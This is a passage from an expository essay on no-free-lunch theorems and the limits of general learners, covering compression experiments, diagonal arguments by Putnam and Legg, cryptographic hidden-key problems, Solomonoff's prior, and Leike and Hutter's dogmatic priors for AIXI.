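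They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the programs needed to decompress them. If the data were uniformly random, the probability of compressing them this far would be below 10 to the power of minus 1.2 billion for the reviews and 10 to the power of minus 47 billion for the speech. Wasteful file formats could account for part of the compression, so they also compressed shuffled versions of the data, which took up 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. Much of the saving on the reviews, and some of the saving on the speech, therefore came from how the data were arranged.

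Labels can be compressed too, if a trained model predicts them. Suppose two labels are equally common, and a model gives one of them 90% probability each time and is right nine times in ten. A suitable code then needs about 0.47 bits per label instead of 1, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the model. With enough labels, the total saving exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the model. Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks this way to compress the labels of two standard sets of small photographs and of most of the tabular datasets they tried.

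For random labels, they give a theorem instead of an experiment. If each label is drawn independently and uniformly, then with high probability no model of limited size can do appreciably better than chance on a large enough dataset, even on the data used to train it. A small model that did better would be a short description of the labels, and almost all random labellings have none. This is itself a no-free-lunch theorem, and it shows that the difficulty arises because the data can't be compressed.

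None of this shows that different kinds of real data have the same structure, but Goldblum and colleagues ran a better test of that using convolutional networks, which are neural networks designed for images. These networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting pictures. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relationship, so the network's bias towards local patterns should have been useless or even harmful, but the network still performed well on new cases.

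Simplicity can explain most of this performance, because of a bound that links the length of a model's description to its error on new data. If a trained model can be described in K bits (using a code fixed in advance) and n is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With K = 2,000, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.12. For the networks trained on tables, the bound came close to the error that Goldblum and colleagues measured. This shows that a bias can be useful on problems very different from those engineers chose it for, although it does not show that such a network would match a method designed for tables.

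The bound holds whatever the true labelling is, but it isn't a free lunch, because it limits only the gap between training error and test error. If the labels are random, a short model will have a high training error. As Ebtekar and colleagues put it, one can guarantee that a learner won't overfit (do much worse on new data than in training) or that it won't underfit (do badly even in training), but apparently not both.

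Goldblum and colleagues also looked for a preference for simplicity in language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetical formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the sequences' complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces them. OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to more complex sequences, and its largest version assigned more probability to simple sequences than much smaller versions did. GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so they also tested untrained copies of the older GPT-2 with random weights. These also produced simple binary sequences far more often than a uniform distribution would, although trained copies showed a stronger preference.

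GPT-2 and GPT-3 date from 2019 and 2020, but the result for untrained networks depends less on the age of the model because it concerns a type of architecture, not what a particular system has learned. Its biggest weakness is the narrow measure of simplicity in the main test. The sequences were ten bits long, and their complexity was the length of the pattern they repeat, so the test measured a bias toward repetition, which is much narrower than a bias toward short programs in general.

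Later work suggests why networks might have a broader bias. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that choosing a wide network's weights at random disproportionately produces functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They also cite a 2026 paper by Arthur Jacot that relates the size of a network's weights, under certain assumptions, to the size of the smallest circuit that does the same job. It remains open whether the bias extends to all short programs and how much it matters for the training methods people use.

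Goldblum and colleagues dispute the view that the no-free-lunch theorems require an expert to choose a suitable method for each problem. They argue that automatic selection works well enough. They calculate that if a program uses 20,000 held-out examples to pick the best of 100 million models, then with more than 99% probability the chosen model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The formula they cite actually gives 2.4 points. This is a strong practical argument against hand-picking, but it assumes that the new data come from the same source as the held-out examples and that at least one of the models is good.

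### Does the evidence refute the theorems?

The compression experiments are good evidence against a uniform distribution, but using them to defend a learner means specifying which problems count. Goldblum and colleagues accept that the practical relevance of the textbook theorem depends on the distribution of real problems and on how well a learner's bias fits that distribution, which is very close to the relativity claim. Wolpert likewise regards a prior in favour of short programs as entirely consistent with his theorems, since it is one more choice of P(f).

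Ebtekar and colleagues ask what the data are simple relative to, and why anyone should expect future data to be simple in the same way. The compression figures for reviews and speech, for example, measure complexity relative to the programming language Python. An appeal to past success is itself an inductive argument, and a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning to learn applies to it.

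This is a concession to the relativity claim but not to the no-generality claim. If the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, one learner might handle almost all of them, and the qualifier "relative to problems with that structure" would rarely matter in practice. The evidence only partly supports this. Low complexity does not ensure that a given learner will succeed, and Goldblum and colleagues themselves point out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, fail on some simple problems with recursive structure.

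### Learners that take their bias as an input

The discussion so far treats a learner as a rule that turns data into predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods also need a second input, a model that expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. For example, the rule "choose the function that makes the fewest errors on the training data" gives no answer until someone supplies a set of functions to choose from. It produces one learner with the straight lines from the earlier example and another with the cubics. Similarly, a Bayesian method needs a prior.

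One can judge such a method by how well it performs relative to whatever model it is given. If the model is a set of functions and there is enough data for the size of the set, choosing the function with the fewest errors on the data gives predictions nearly as good as those of the best function in the set. Choosing the function with the most errors offers no such guarantee, which is a reason to prefer the first rule even though the learners both rules produce have the same average performance over all problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation against anti-cross-validation in the same way. The case for Bayesian methods is even simpler if the prior expresses someone's actual beliefs, because that person must then expect the method's predictions to be the best available.

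The same idea offers a partial answer to Hume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accuses Hume of moving from "every inductive inference needs some assumption" to "there is some assumption that every inductive inference needs". This is like concluding from "everyone has a mother" that "someone is everyone's mother". If each inference rests on its own local assumption, nobody has to defend a single principle that nature is uniform. A doctor interpreting a blood test relies on facts about blood, and an astronomer relies on facts about orbits. But people learned these facts by induction too, using further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this regress may never end.

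Their distinction affects what counts as general. A procedure that accepts any model can be general in a useful sense, since people can apply it to both blood tests and orbits. But once someone has chosen the model, the procedure and the model together form an ordinary learner that takes only data, and the theorems apply to it. The same is true of an AI system that chooses its own models by a fixed rule. If people choose the models instead, some of the apparent generality comes from those people.

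## Problems built to defeat a learner

The textbook no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that every learner fails on some problem, but its proof averages over coin tosses and gives little idea of what such a problem looks like. An adversarial problem is one chosen or built so that a particular learner, or every feasible learner, fails on it. The usual way to build one is to remove practical structure, meaning the regularities that everyday problems share and a learner can exploit with feasible resources. The problem may have no regularity, its regularity may be the exact opposite of what the learner predicts, or finding the regularity may take more computing than anyone has.

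Whether failure on such a problem counts against a learner's generality depends on whether we require reliability or optimality, which Sterkenburg (2026) distinguishes in *Solomonoff Induction*. A predictor is reliable for a class of problems if its predictions eventually become correct on all of them. It is optimal if it never does much worse than any other method, so an optimal predictor may still fail on problems where every other method fails. Sterkenburg compares optimality to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to defend induction by showing that it succeeds whenever success is possible.

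### Problems without a pattern

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin once a second and a learner tries to predict each result. This is the uniform distribution over sequences again, so past results don't help predict the next one, and every predictor will be right half the time on average.

Some rivals will still appear to do better. If a thousand predictors each guess 100 tosses of a fair coin, about 28 should get 60 or more right by luck, but nobody could identify them in advance. A learner that fails at this task is unreliable but may still be optimal, and its failure is no reason to call it less general than any other learner.

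Patternless problems can still affect whether a learner counts as general if the definition has a fixed pass mark. Suppose coin tosses make up 10% of the task distribution and a learner averages 0.95 on everything else. Its overall average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, so it would fail a test that requires 0.92. Every other learner also averages 0.5 on the coin tosses, so the ranking does not change.

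### Always the opposite of the prediction

In a diagonal problem, the next item is always the opposite of what one particular learner predicts. Suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 in a tie. It starts with a tie and guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. That restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. The predictor gets every bit of 1, 0, 1, 0, ... wrong, even though the rule "start with 1, then alternate" predicts the whole sequence correctly.

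The alternating rule has a diagonal sequence too. It guesses 1 first, so the first bit is 0. It then guesses 1 again, because 1 is the opposite of 0, so the second bit is also 0. The full sequence is 0, 0, 0, 0, ..., and the majority predictor gets every bit of it right, just as the alternating rule does on the majority predictor's diagonal sequence.

The two predictors can be combined by following whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, and the majority predictor when they are tied. The combination makes one mistake on the alternating sequence and none on the sequence of all zeros. But it gets every bit wrong on 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., which consists of runs of three after the first two bits.

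The same recipe works on any predictor that a computer can run. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the bits before it. Because the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, and a program that generates the sequence can predict it perfectly.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, whose inductive logic tried to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam wanted a universal learning machine to be computable and to eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate. No machine can do both, since a computable machine never detects the pattern in its own diagonal sequence. Putnam presented this as an argument that no "cleverest possible" learning machine can exist.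 He added, in a passage that Belot quotes, that one can always build a better machine, so there is no best one, as in Belot's own results. The combined predictor above is a small example, because it learns every sequence that either of its parts learns.

Putnam thought that scientists avoid the difficulty by relying on theories. On his account, a scientist accepts the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and so eventually settles on the true hypothesis if somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that this method has the same problem as Carnap's. Once a fixed computable procedure supplies the hypotheses, the method becomes an ordinary computable learner with its own diagonal sequence, as do other methods that take their assumptions as an input.

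Giving the learner more than ordinary computing power doesn't help either, if the procedure that builds the sequence gets the same power. Sterkenburg points out that the proof still works when both can consult a solution to the halting problem.

### How complex a good predictor must be

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step, and that the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a fixed constant. A simple predictor therefore fails even on some simple sequences. The bound holds because a program can generate the sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions to run it and flip its output.

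This gives a lower limit on how complex a powerful predictor must be. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, meaning that it eventually stops making mistakes on each one. Its diagonal sequence must have complexity greater than n, because the predictor never learns that sequence. But the diagonal sequence is at most a constant c more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be greater than n − c. If c were 100 bits, for example, a predictor that could learn every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits would have a complexity of more than 9,900 bits.

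Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size is enough. It stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that would go on producing output forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output, and then follows one that agrees with the data so far. Because it has h, it doesn't have to wait for programs that will never produce anything more. With n = 10,000, storing h takes about 10,028 bits, and the instructions add a constant. No general method exists for finding h, so the proof shows that such a predictor exists but not how to build it.

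The limit applies to learning every sequence up to a given complexity, but a simple predictor can still learn some very complex ones. A program that always guesses 0 will be right about every bit after the first million in a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros. The limit is also less restrictive for large systems than for small ones. A neural network with ten billion 16-bit parameters takes 160 billion bits to write down in full. Its diagonal sequence might be nearly as complex as that, so Legg's theorem does not imply that the network must fail on anything most people would call simple.

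Computing time matters too. Legg proves that if some program can produce the nth bit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n, then one fixed and fairly simple predictor eventually learns the sequence. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are therefore practically impossible to generate. But the simple predictor is too slow to use. It tries every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which by the fiftieth bit takes about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. A learner that has to answer in reasonable time cannot work this way, and generating its own diagonal sequence takes barely more computation than running the learner, because the only extra step is flipping each predicted bit. Legg notes that versions of the theorems hold for measures of complexity that include time.

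Legg also concludes that there is a limit to proving that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given level of complexity. In any consistent formal system rich enough to express such a claim, no proof is possible once the level is high enough. Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, and infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This is probably less of an obstacle for engineers than it sounds, because they rarely need a guarantee that covers every sequence up to some complexity, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe to generate.

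### Predicting at random

A predictor that guesses by tossing a coin has an even chance of getting each bit right, so no sequence can make it wrong every time. Legg shows that randomness helps a predictor no further than this. A program that builds the sequence can simulate the predictor many times, estimate how likely it is to guess each bit, and choose the less likely one. The predictor is then right no more than about half the time, while another predictor built with the rule that generates the sequence is always right.

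The same trick works against forecasters who give probabilities. A standard penalty for a forecast is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecast of 50% has a penalty of one bit. If the next item is always one to which the forecaster gave 50% or less, its penalty grows by at least one bit each time. After a thousand items, its total penalty is at least a thousand bits, while a forecaster that computes the sequence has a penalty of zero. Sterkenburg concludes that, by this measure, no computable forecaster is optimal even among computable forecasters.

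Statisticians reached a related result through weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) describes, for any fixed forecasting method, a climate in which that method is not calibrated. When the forecast is at most 50%, the true chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher, and when it is above 50%, the true chance is 100% minus the forecast. Rain then has an 80% chance on days with a forecast of 30%, and a 30% chance on days with a forecast of 70%. Philip Dawid gave a different proof in a comment on Oakes the same year, and concluded that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction.

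Randomising does help with calibration. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, cites a proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who chooses each forecast partly at random can be calibrated on every sequence with probability 1, provided nature chooses the weather before seeing which forecast was drawn. V'yugin adds that the forecasts must also become more and more precise. If they are always whole percentages, nature can repeatedly push the calibration error back up to at least a quarter of a percentage point, though an error of that size would matter little to a weather service.

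This does not restore the ability to predict, because calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... but misses an obvious pattern. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) reports a proof by Mark Schervish that on uncountably many sequences, every computable forecasting method that doesn't randomise fails a basic test of calibration. None of these sequences is computable, since a program that generated one could forecast every item with certainty and would be calibrated.

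### Could anyone meet a diagonal problem?

Carnap raised an early version of the objection that such problems never occur. One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. According to Sterkenburg, Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider a law like that. He proposed to consider only laws of "finite span", in which the probability of each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols immediately before it.

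For deterministic laws, this restriction makes complete success possible. Every sequence that obeys such a law eventually repeats itself. A learner can work through a list of all eventually repeating sequences, always using the first one that fits the data, and in time it will reach the right one and stay with it. This learner's diagonal sequence never settles into repetition, so it lies outside the class. A learner with a poorer bias can still fail on sequences within the class. For example, the alternating sequence that defeats the majority predictor has a span of one.

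The diagonal sequence of a sophisticated learner is very unlikely to arise by accident, because producing it means simulating the learner. But anyone with an up-to-date copy, including everything the learner has learned so far, can produce it with roughly the computation needed to run the learner. A program that plays rock-paper-scissors by a fixed rule will lose every round to an opponent who runs the same program on the same history and plays whatever beats its choice. Always choosing at random would hold the opponent to an even record on average, but it would also prevent the program from exploiting a weaker opponent's habits. Spammers with a copy of a filter can test each message before they send it, and researchers have used related methods to beat strong Go programs.

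A forecast can also make itself wrong without an adversary. If a navigation app announces that a bridge is clear, so many drivers may head there that they cause a jam, and if it announces a jam, the bridge may stay clear. The app can avoid this by sending only some drivers to the bridge, but a forecaster who has to give everyone the same yes-or-no answer cannot.

By the standard of optimality, a diagonal failure counts against the learner because some rival predicts the sequence perfectly. But every computable learner has such a failure, so its existence can't show that one learner is less general than another. An environment that read each learner's code and always output the opposite of its prediction would give every deterministic predictor a score of zero. The form of the diagonal sequence and the range of other learners that can predict it are more informative. Failing on 1, 0, 1, 0,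 ... is strong evidence that a predictor is narrow, since the pattern is common and many simple learners detect it. Failing on a sequence that only someone with a copy of the learner could have produced is much weaker evidence of how the learner will do elsewhere, although it matters a great deal if the learner faces adversaries.

### When the adversary controls only part of the data

In a diagonal problem, the adversary chooses the bits that the learner has to predict. A learner's own behaviour can also make its data unusual, though in a milder way. An agent that learns from the results of its actions uses its predictions to choose those actions, so part of its data depends on the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what a universal predictor can learn in this situation. This predictor is an idealisation,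 based on Solomonoff induction, that no computer can run. It starts from a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more weight to those with shorter programs.

Wyeth and Hutter use an environment about as simple as one can be. At each step the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit back as its reward. They consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the agent's actions, and show that for some sequences of actions the predictor never becomes fully confident of the rule. The probability it gives to the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed level short of 1, even though a person would soon notice that the reward always equals the action.

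The failure is narrow because rescaling the predictor's probabilities removes it. The universal prior includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. The usual remedy is to rescale them to add up to exactly 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the rescaled predictor learns the copying rule, with its probability for the correct reward tending to 1 whatever the actions are. The same holds for every deterministic environment that follows a computable rule and keeps responding. The probability that the original predictor failed to give the correct reward must therefore have gone mostly to the sequence ending, not to the wrong reward.

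An adversary who controls only the actions therefore cannot stop this predictor from learning how a deterministic environment responds to them. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this result does not extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also caution that a real agent of this kind might never produce the problematic actions. For example, an agent might always output 1 to collect the reward, and the original predictor learns that sequence easily.

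### Rules hidden by a key

In a hidden-key problem, a short rule generates the data, but no feasible learner can find that rule without the secret key. Encryption relies on such problems. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website agree on a short key, which a cipher can stretch into a long stream of bits that scrambles their messages. A program of a few kilobytes can reproduce the whole stream from the key, so even a billion bits of it have low Kolmogorov complexity, but the stream looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

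Unlike a record of coin tosses, the data contain the answer. An observer who knows the cipher and has seen 256 bits of the stream could in principle identify a 128-bit key, because a wrong key is extremely unlikely to fit all of them. But there are 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tested a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A 20-bit key would have only about a million possibilities, which a laptop could check almost at once. The obstacle with the 128-bit key is therefore the amount of computation, and more data would not remove it.

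Cryptographers make this precise with a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key whose outputs no feasible procedure can distinguish from random ones, even if it can choose the inputs. No feasible procedure can learn such a function either. Suppose a feasible learner could study some of the outputs, each a single bit, and then reliably predict 60% of new ones. Testing it on a thousand new inputs would distinguish the function from a random one, because it would get about 600 right if the function were pseudorandom and about 500 if the outputs were truly random. By definition, no feasible procedure can do this, so no such learner exists.

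This resembles a no-free-lunch theorem, but the average is only over the possible keys. The earlier averaging theorems were easy to dismiss because they assumed a uniform distribution over all functions. Here every function in the class has a short, fast program, and all feasible learners still score close to 50%. A preference for simple hypotheses is therefore not enough to make simple data learnable, because the learner also has to find the right hypothesis in the time available.

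Hash functions are an even starker case. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint and is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose that someone picks a random string of 256 bits, publishes its fingerprint and asks for a string that produces it. A tiny program that stores the original string can answer immediately, while a system that can prove theorems and write software can do little better than guess. No feasible learner can therefore match every other program on every task. The system is still more general than the tiny program, which would fail on the next fingerprint and can't do anything else.

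Whether failure here counts against a learner's generality depends on which programs it is compared with. If they include programs that already contain the key, nearly every learner falls short of optimality. But those programs succeed only because someone supplied the key, and the low-regret standard of Ebtekar and colleagues would exclude them because nobody without the key could plausibly have chosen them. With those programs excluded, no other program does better, and we can't infer anything about the learner's generality from its failure. Failure would count against a learner that had been given both the key and the cipher's instructions.

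Hidden-key problems are common, since most people with a phone use encryption every day. But people design these problems to be unlearnable and usually want every learner without the key to fail, so their being common gives little reason to expect similar problems in medicine or physics, where nobody has tried to hide the rules. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is as hard as it seems, either. Cryptographers trust their ciphers mainly because many years of attacks have failed, which shows only that the methods people have tried don't recover the key. If one learner found a feasible way to recover such keys, other learners' failure to do so would start to count against their generality.

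## Whether one prior can serve for every problem

A bias that helps on some problems hurts on others, but the harm might be small enough to ignore. The most ambitious attempt to find a bias that does so little harm assumes only that some program could generate the data. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) compares treating every possible output as equally likely with treating problems as programs. In the first case, the no-free-lunch theorems apply and no method beats any other on average. In the second, there are infinitely many programs, so no distribution can give them all the same weight. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed giving more weight to the short ones.

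### Solomonoff's prior

Imagine writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit and then running it on a universal computer. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Any particular program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add bits to another program in the sum. A program has about a million times the weight of one that is 20 bits longer.

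The probability that the next bit after x is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits that continues with 1 and one of 13 bits that continues with 0. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 8/9. In reality infinitely many programs fit any data, but the very long ones add little to the sum.

The prior can also be a weighted average over every source that a computer can simulate, including random ones such as a biased coin. A source whose shortest program has K bits gets weight 2^(−K). If K is 100, the average gives each string at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the source gives it, because the other terms in the average cannot be negative. If the penalty for a forecast is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the universal predictor's total penalty therefore exceeds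 the source's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg proves that a bound of this kind holds for any mixture of predictors on every sequence.

A bound on squared error follows. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is a and the forecast is b. The expected extra penalty at that step, using natural logarithms, is at least 2(a − b)². A hundred bits equal 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3, in natural units. The total expected squared error, over the whole infinite sequence, is therefore at most 69.3/2, or about 35. In general,

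Σ E[(a − b)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K.

A total squared error of 35 allows forecasts to be wrong by 0.1 about 3,500 times, or by 0.5 about 140 times. Over a million steps, the average squared error can't exceed 0.000035. The bound also holds for patternless data such as fair coin flips, because a very short program can describe a fair coin, and the predictor soon learns to forecast about 50%.

The bound is much weaker for complex sources. If the shortest program has a million bits, the bound allows a total squared error of about 347,000. A single squared error never exceeds 1, so the total over ten thousand observations cannot exceed 10,000, and the bound guarantees nothing about them.

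Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say that Solomonoff's method arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal induction. They also argue that one can restate any inductive problem, such as classifying images, as predicting the next item in a sequence. If so, Solomonoff's prior would cover all inductive problems.

### A measure of intelligence with the same weights

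In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used these weights to define the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν).

The sum runs over all computable environments ν, which here return rewards as well as observations. V(π, ν) is the agent's expected total reward in ν, scaled between 0 and 1, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 30 bits long has a weight of about a billionth.

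This is Majumdar's average score, except that program length determines the task distribution and computing is unlimited. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest score. It predicts the results of its actions with a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, questions whether the intelligence measure should give short programs more weight. Preferring simple programs makes sense in prediction, where programs are possible answers. In the intelligence measure, programs are the environments an agent is tested in, and longer ones can be harder, so they arguably deserve more weight. But the weights of infinitely many environments can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. A finite number of environments therefore determines nearly all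 of an agent's score, and a few lucky early moves in simple ones may count for more than good play in difficult ones. Hibbard grants that short programs might still deserve their weight if the aim is to reflect how often an environment is likely to occur.

### A predictor that no computer can run

Assuming that data come from a computable source is still an assumption. Sterkenburg quotes Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". One reply is that the prior only needs to match every method available to statisticians. The bound on the penalty guarantees this for computable methods, even if the data are not computable.

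The universal predictor cannot be computable either, because every computable predictor has a diagonal sequence. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with x. But it can't always tell how much weight is still missing, because a program that has run for a long time without printing anything might still print x. The forecasts are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such numbers. Sterkenburg shows that a later approximation of a forecast can be less accurate than an earlier one.

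Anyone using this method must eventually stop calculating and make a forecast. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and the universal guarantee no longer holds. If no computable rule determines when to stop, Sterkenburg argues that calling the method attainable is misleading.

Defenders treat the method as an ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues, for example, ask how much a learner could learn from its data with unlimited computing, and leave computing limits for separate study. Sterkenburg considers the view that Solomonoff's definition is the best compromise between being computable and detecting every computable pattern, but replies that one could equally say it does neither. If a universal prediction method must do both, the right conclusion is that none exists.

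Hidden-key problems show how far the ideal universal predictor is from any feasible learner. If a cipher's program and key together take 20,000 bits, the universal predictor's total squared error on the cipher's output is at most about 6,900, even over a billion bits. Without the key, a feasible learner can do no better than forecast 50% each time, which gives a total squared error of 250 million.

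### When the average is close to the worst case

Averaging usually makes rare failures matter less, but not always under the universal prior. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992 that if inputs of each length are drawn from this prior, an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time.

The proof relies on the worst input being easy to describe. For any algorithm that always finishes, a short program can take n, try every input of length n, and output the one that takes longest. The program's length c is the same for every n, so the worst input has a probability of at least roughly 2^(−c) among inputs of that length. The average running time is therefore at least about 2^(−c) times the worst case, and it can't exceed the worst case.

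Quicksort is a standard way of sorting a list. A basic version needs about 28 million comparisons for a million items in random order, but about 500 billion if they are already sorted. Under a uniform distribution over orderings, a sorted list almost never comes up. But sorted lists are simple, so the universal distribution gives them a fixed share of the probability at every length. If that share were one in a thousand, sorted lists alone would raise the average to at least 500 million comparisons.

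Averaging over everything computable is therefore a stricter standard than it sounds, at least for simple algorithms. For complicated ones, c may be so large that the theorem has no practical consequences. The same is true of learners in Legg and Hutter's measure. An environment built to defeat a simple learner is itself simple, so it can have noticeable weight. An environment built to defeat a network of 160 billion bits is guaranteed a weight of only about 2 to the power of minus 160 billion, which is too little to affect the network's score.

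### Which computer?

Program length also depends on the computer. One universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching computers adds at most the interpreter's length to an object's complexity. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a source with a 100-bit program on the first computer needs at most 1,100 bits on the second. The bound on total squared error then rises from about 35 to about 381. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) accept that universal prediction works in this sense for any choice of computer.

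A constant like this hardly matters over a long enough sequence, but it can matter a great deal for the data someone actually has. Sterkenburg points out that for any given sequence, one can choose two computers that assign it complexities differing by any amount. A universal computer could, for example, have a one-bit command that prints a particular record of a million coin tosses. Another could make the cubic rule that predicts 9 simpler than f(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity, because one can always find a code that gives the most likely strings the shortest descriptions.

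The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that the usual replies to these two objections conflict. One reply to the objection about the choice of computer is that different universal predictors converge as data accumulate. One reply to the objection about incomputability is that computers can approximate these predictors. But the computable approximations don't always converge, so anyone who relies on them can't also use the first reply.

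Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the method works. Averaging over all the sources on Solomonoff's list with any computable set of positive weights produces the same family of universal priors. The guarantee requires only that every source get some weight. Any weighting of an infinite list must give most sources very little, so the guarantee is not evidence that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

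### Agents with bad priors

The choice of computer can do much more damage to an agent than to a predictor. A predictor finds out what happened whether or not its guess was right, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this difference to construct what they call a dogmatic prior.

The construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and an ordinary universal prior. It then adds an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. The new prior puts weight 1/2 on this environment and weight ε/2 on the old prior. It is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

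As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that deviating would end all future reward. It therefore expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating, even if every other possibility gives the maximum reward of 1. It will do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and a dogmatic prior keeps it following a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random.

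The intelligence measure is just as easy to manipulate. In one possible environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. A universal prior can give this environment a weight of 0.999, so that AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some universal prior gives it nearly the highest possible score.

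Hibbard had already described a computer on which the one-bit program "1" runs a chosen environment. That environment gets a weight of one half, and the others can share as little as one likes. In examples like this, every computable environment keeps some weight, but the ranking of agents still depends almost entirely on the choice of computer. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory". Majumdar's relativity theorem uses a similar construction but gives the other tasks no weight.

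Such a strange computer is hard to rule out, because it is hard to say exactly what makes a computer natural. Markus Müller tried to base an answer on how easily computers simulate one another. He looked for a stable probability distribution over computers and found that none exists. Another proposal is to allow only computers that need short interpreters to and from a standard one. This leaves open which computer should be the standard, and it might not exclude dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's figures, if ε is one in a thousand, the dogmatic computer needs at most 10 extra bits to run the standard computer's programs. The standard computer needs a longer interpreter to run the dogmatic computer's programs, but a simple policy such as doing nothing adds little to that interpreter's length.

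A better reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one remedy. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another method, due to Tor Lattimore, whose average shortfall from the best achievable reward tends to zero whichever computer defines the prior. But an agent using this method has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard is also questionable because the best achievable reward depends on where the agent already is, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit can meet it easily.

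Dropping the weights doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets the requirement that no other policy dominate it across all computable environments. Wherever two policies first choose different actions, some environment gives full reward forever after one choice and none after the other, so neither policy dominates.

### Weighting a finite world

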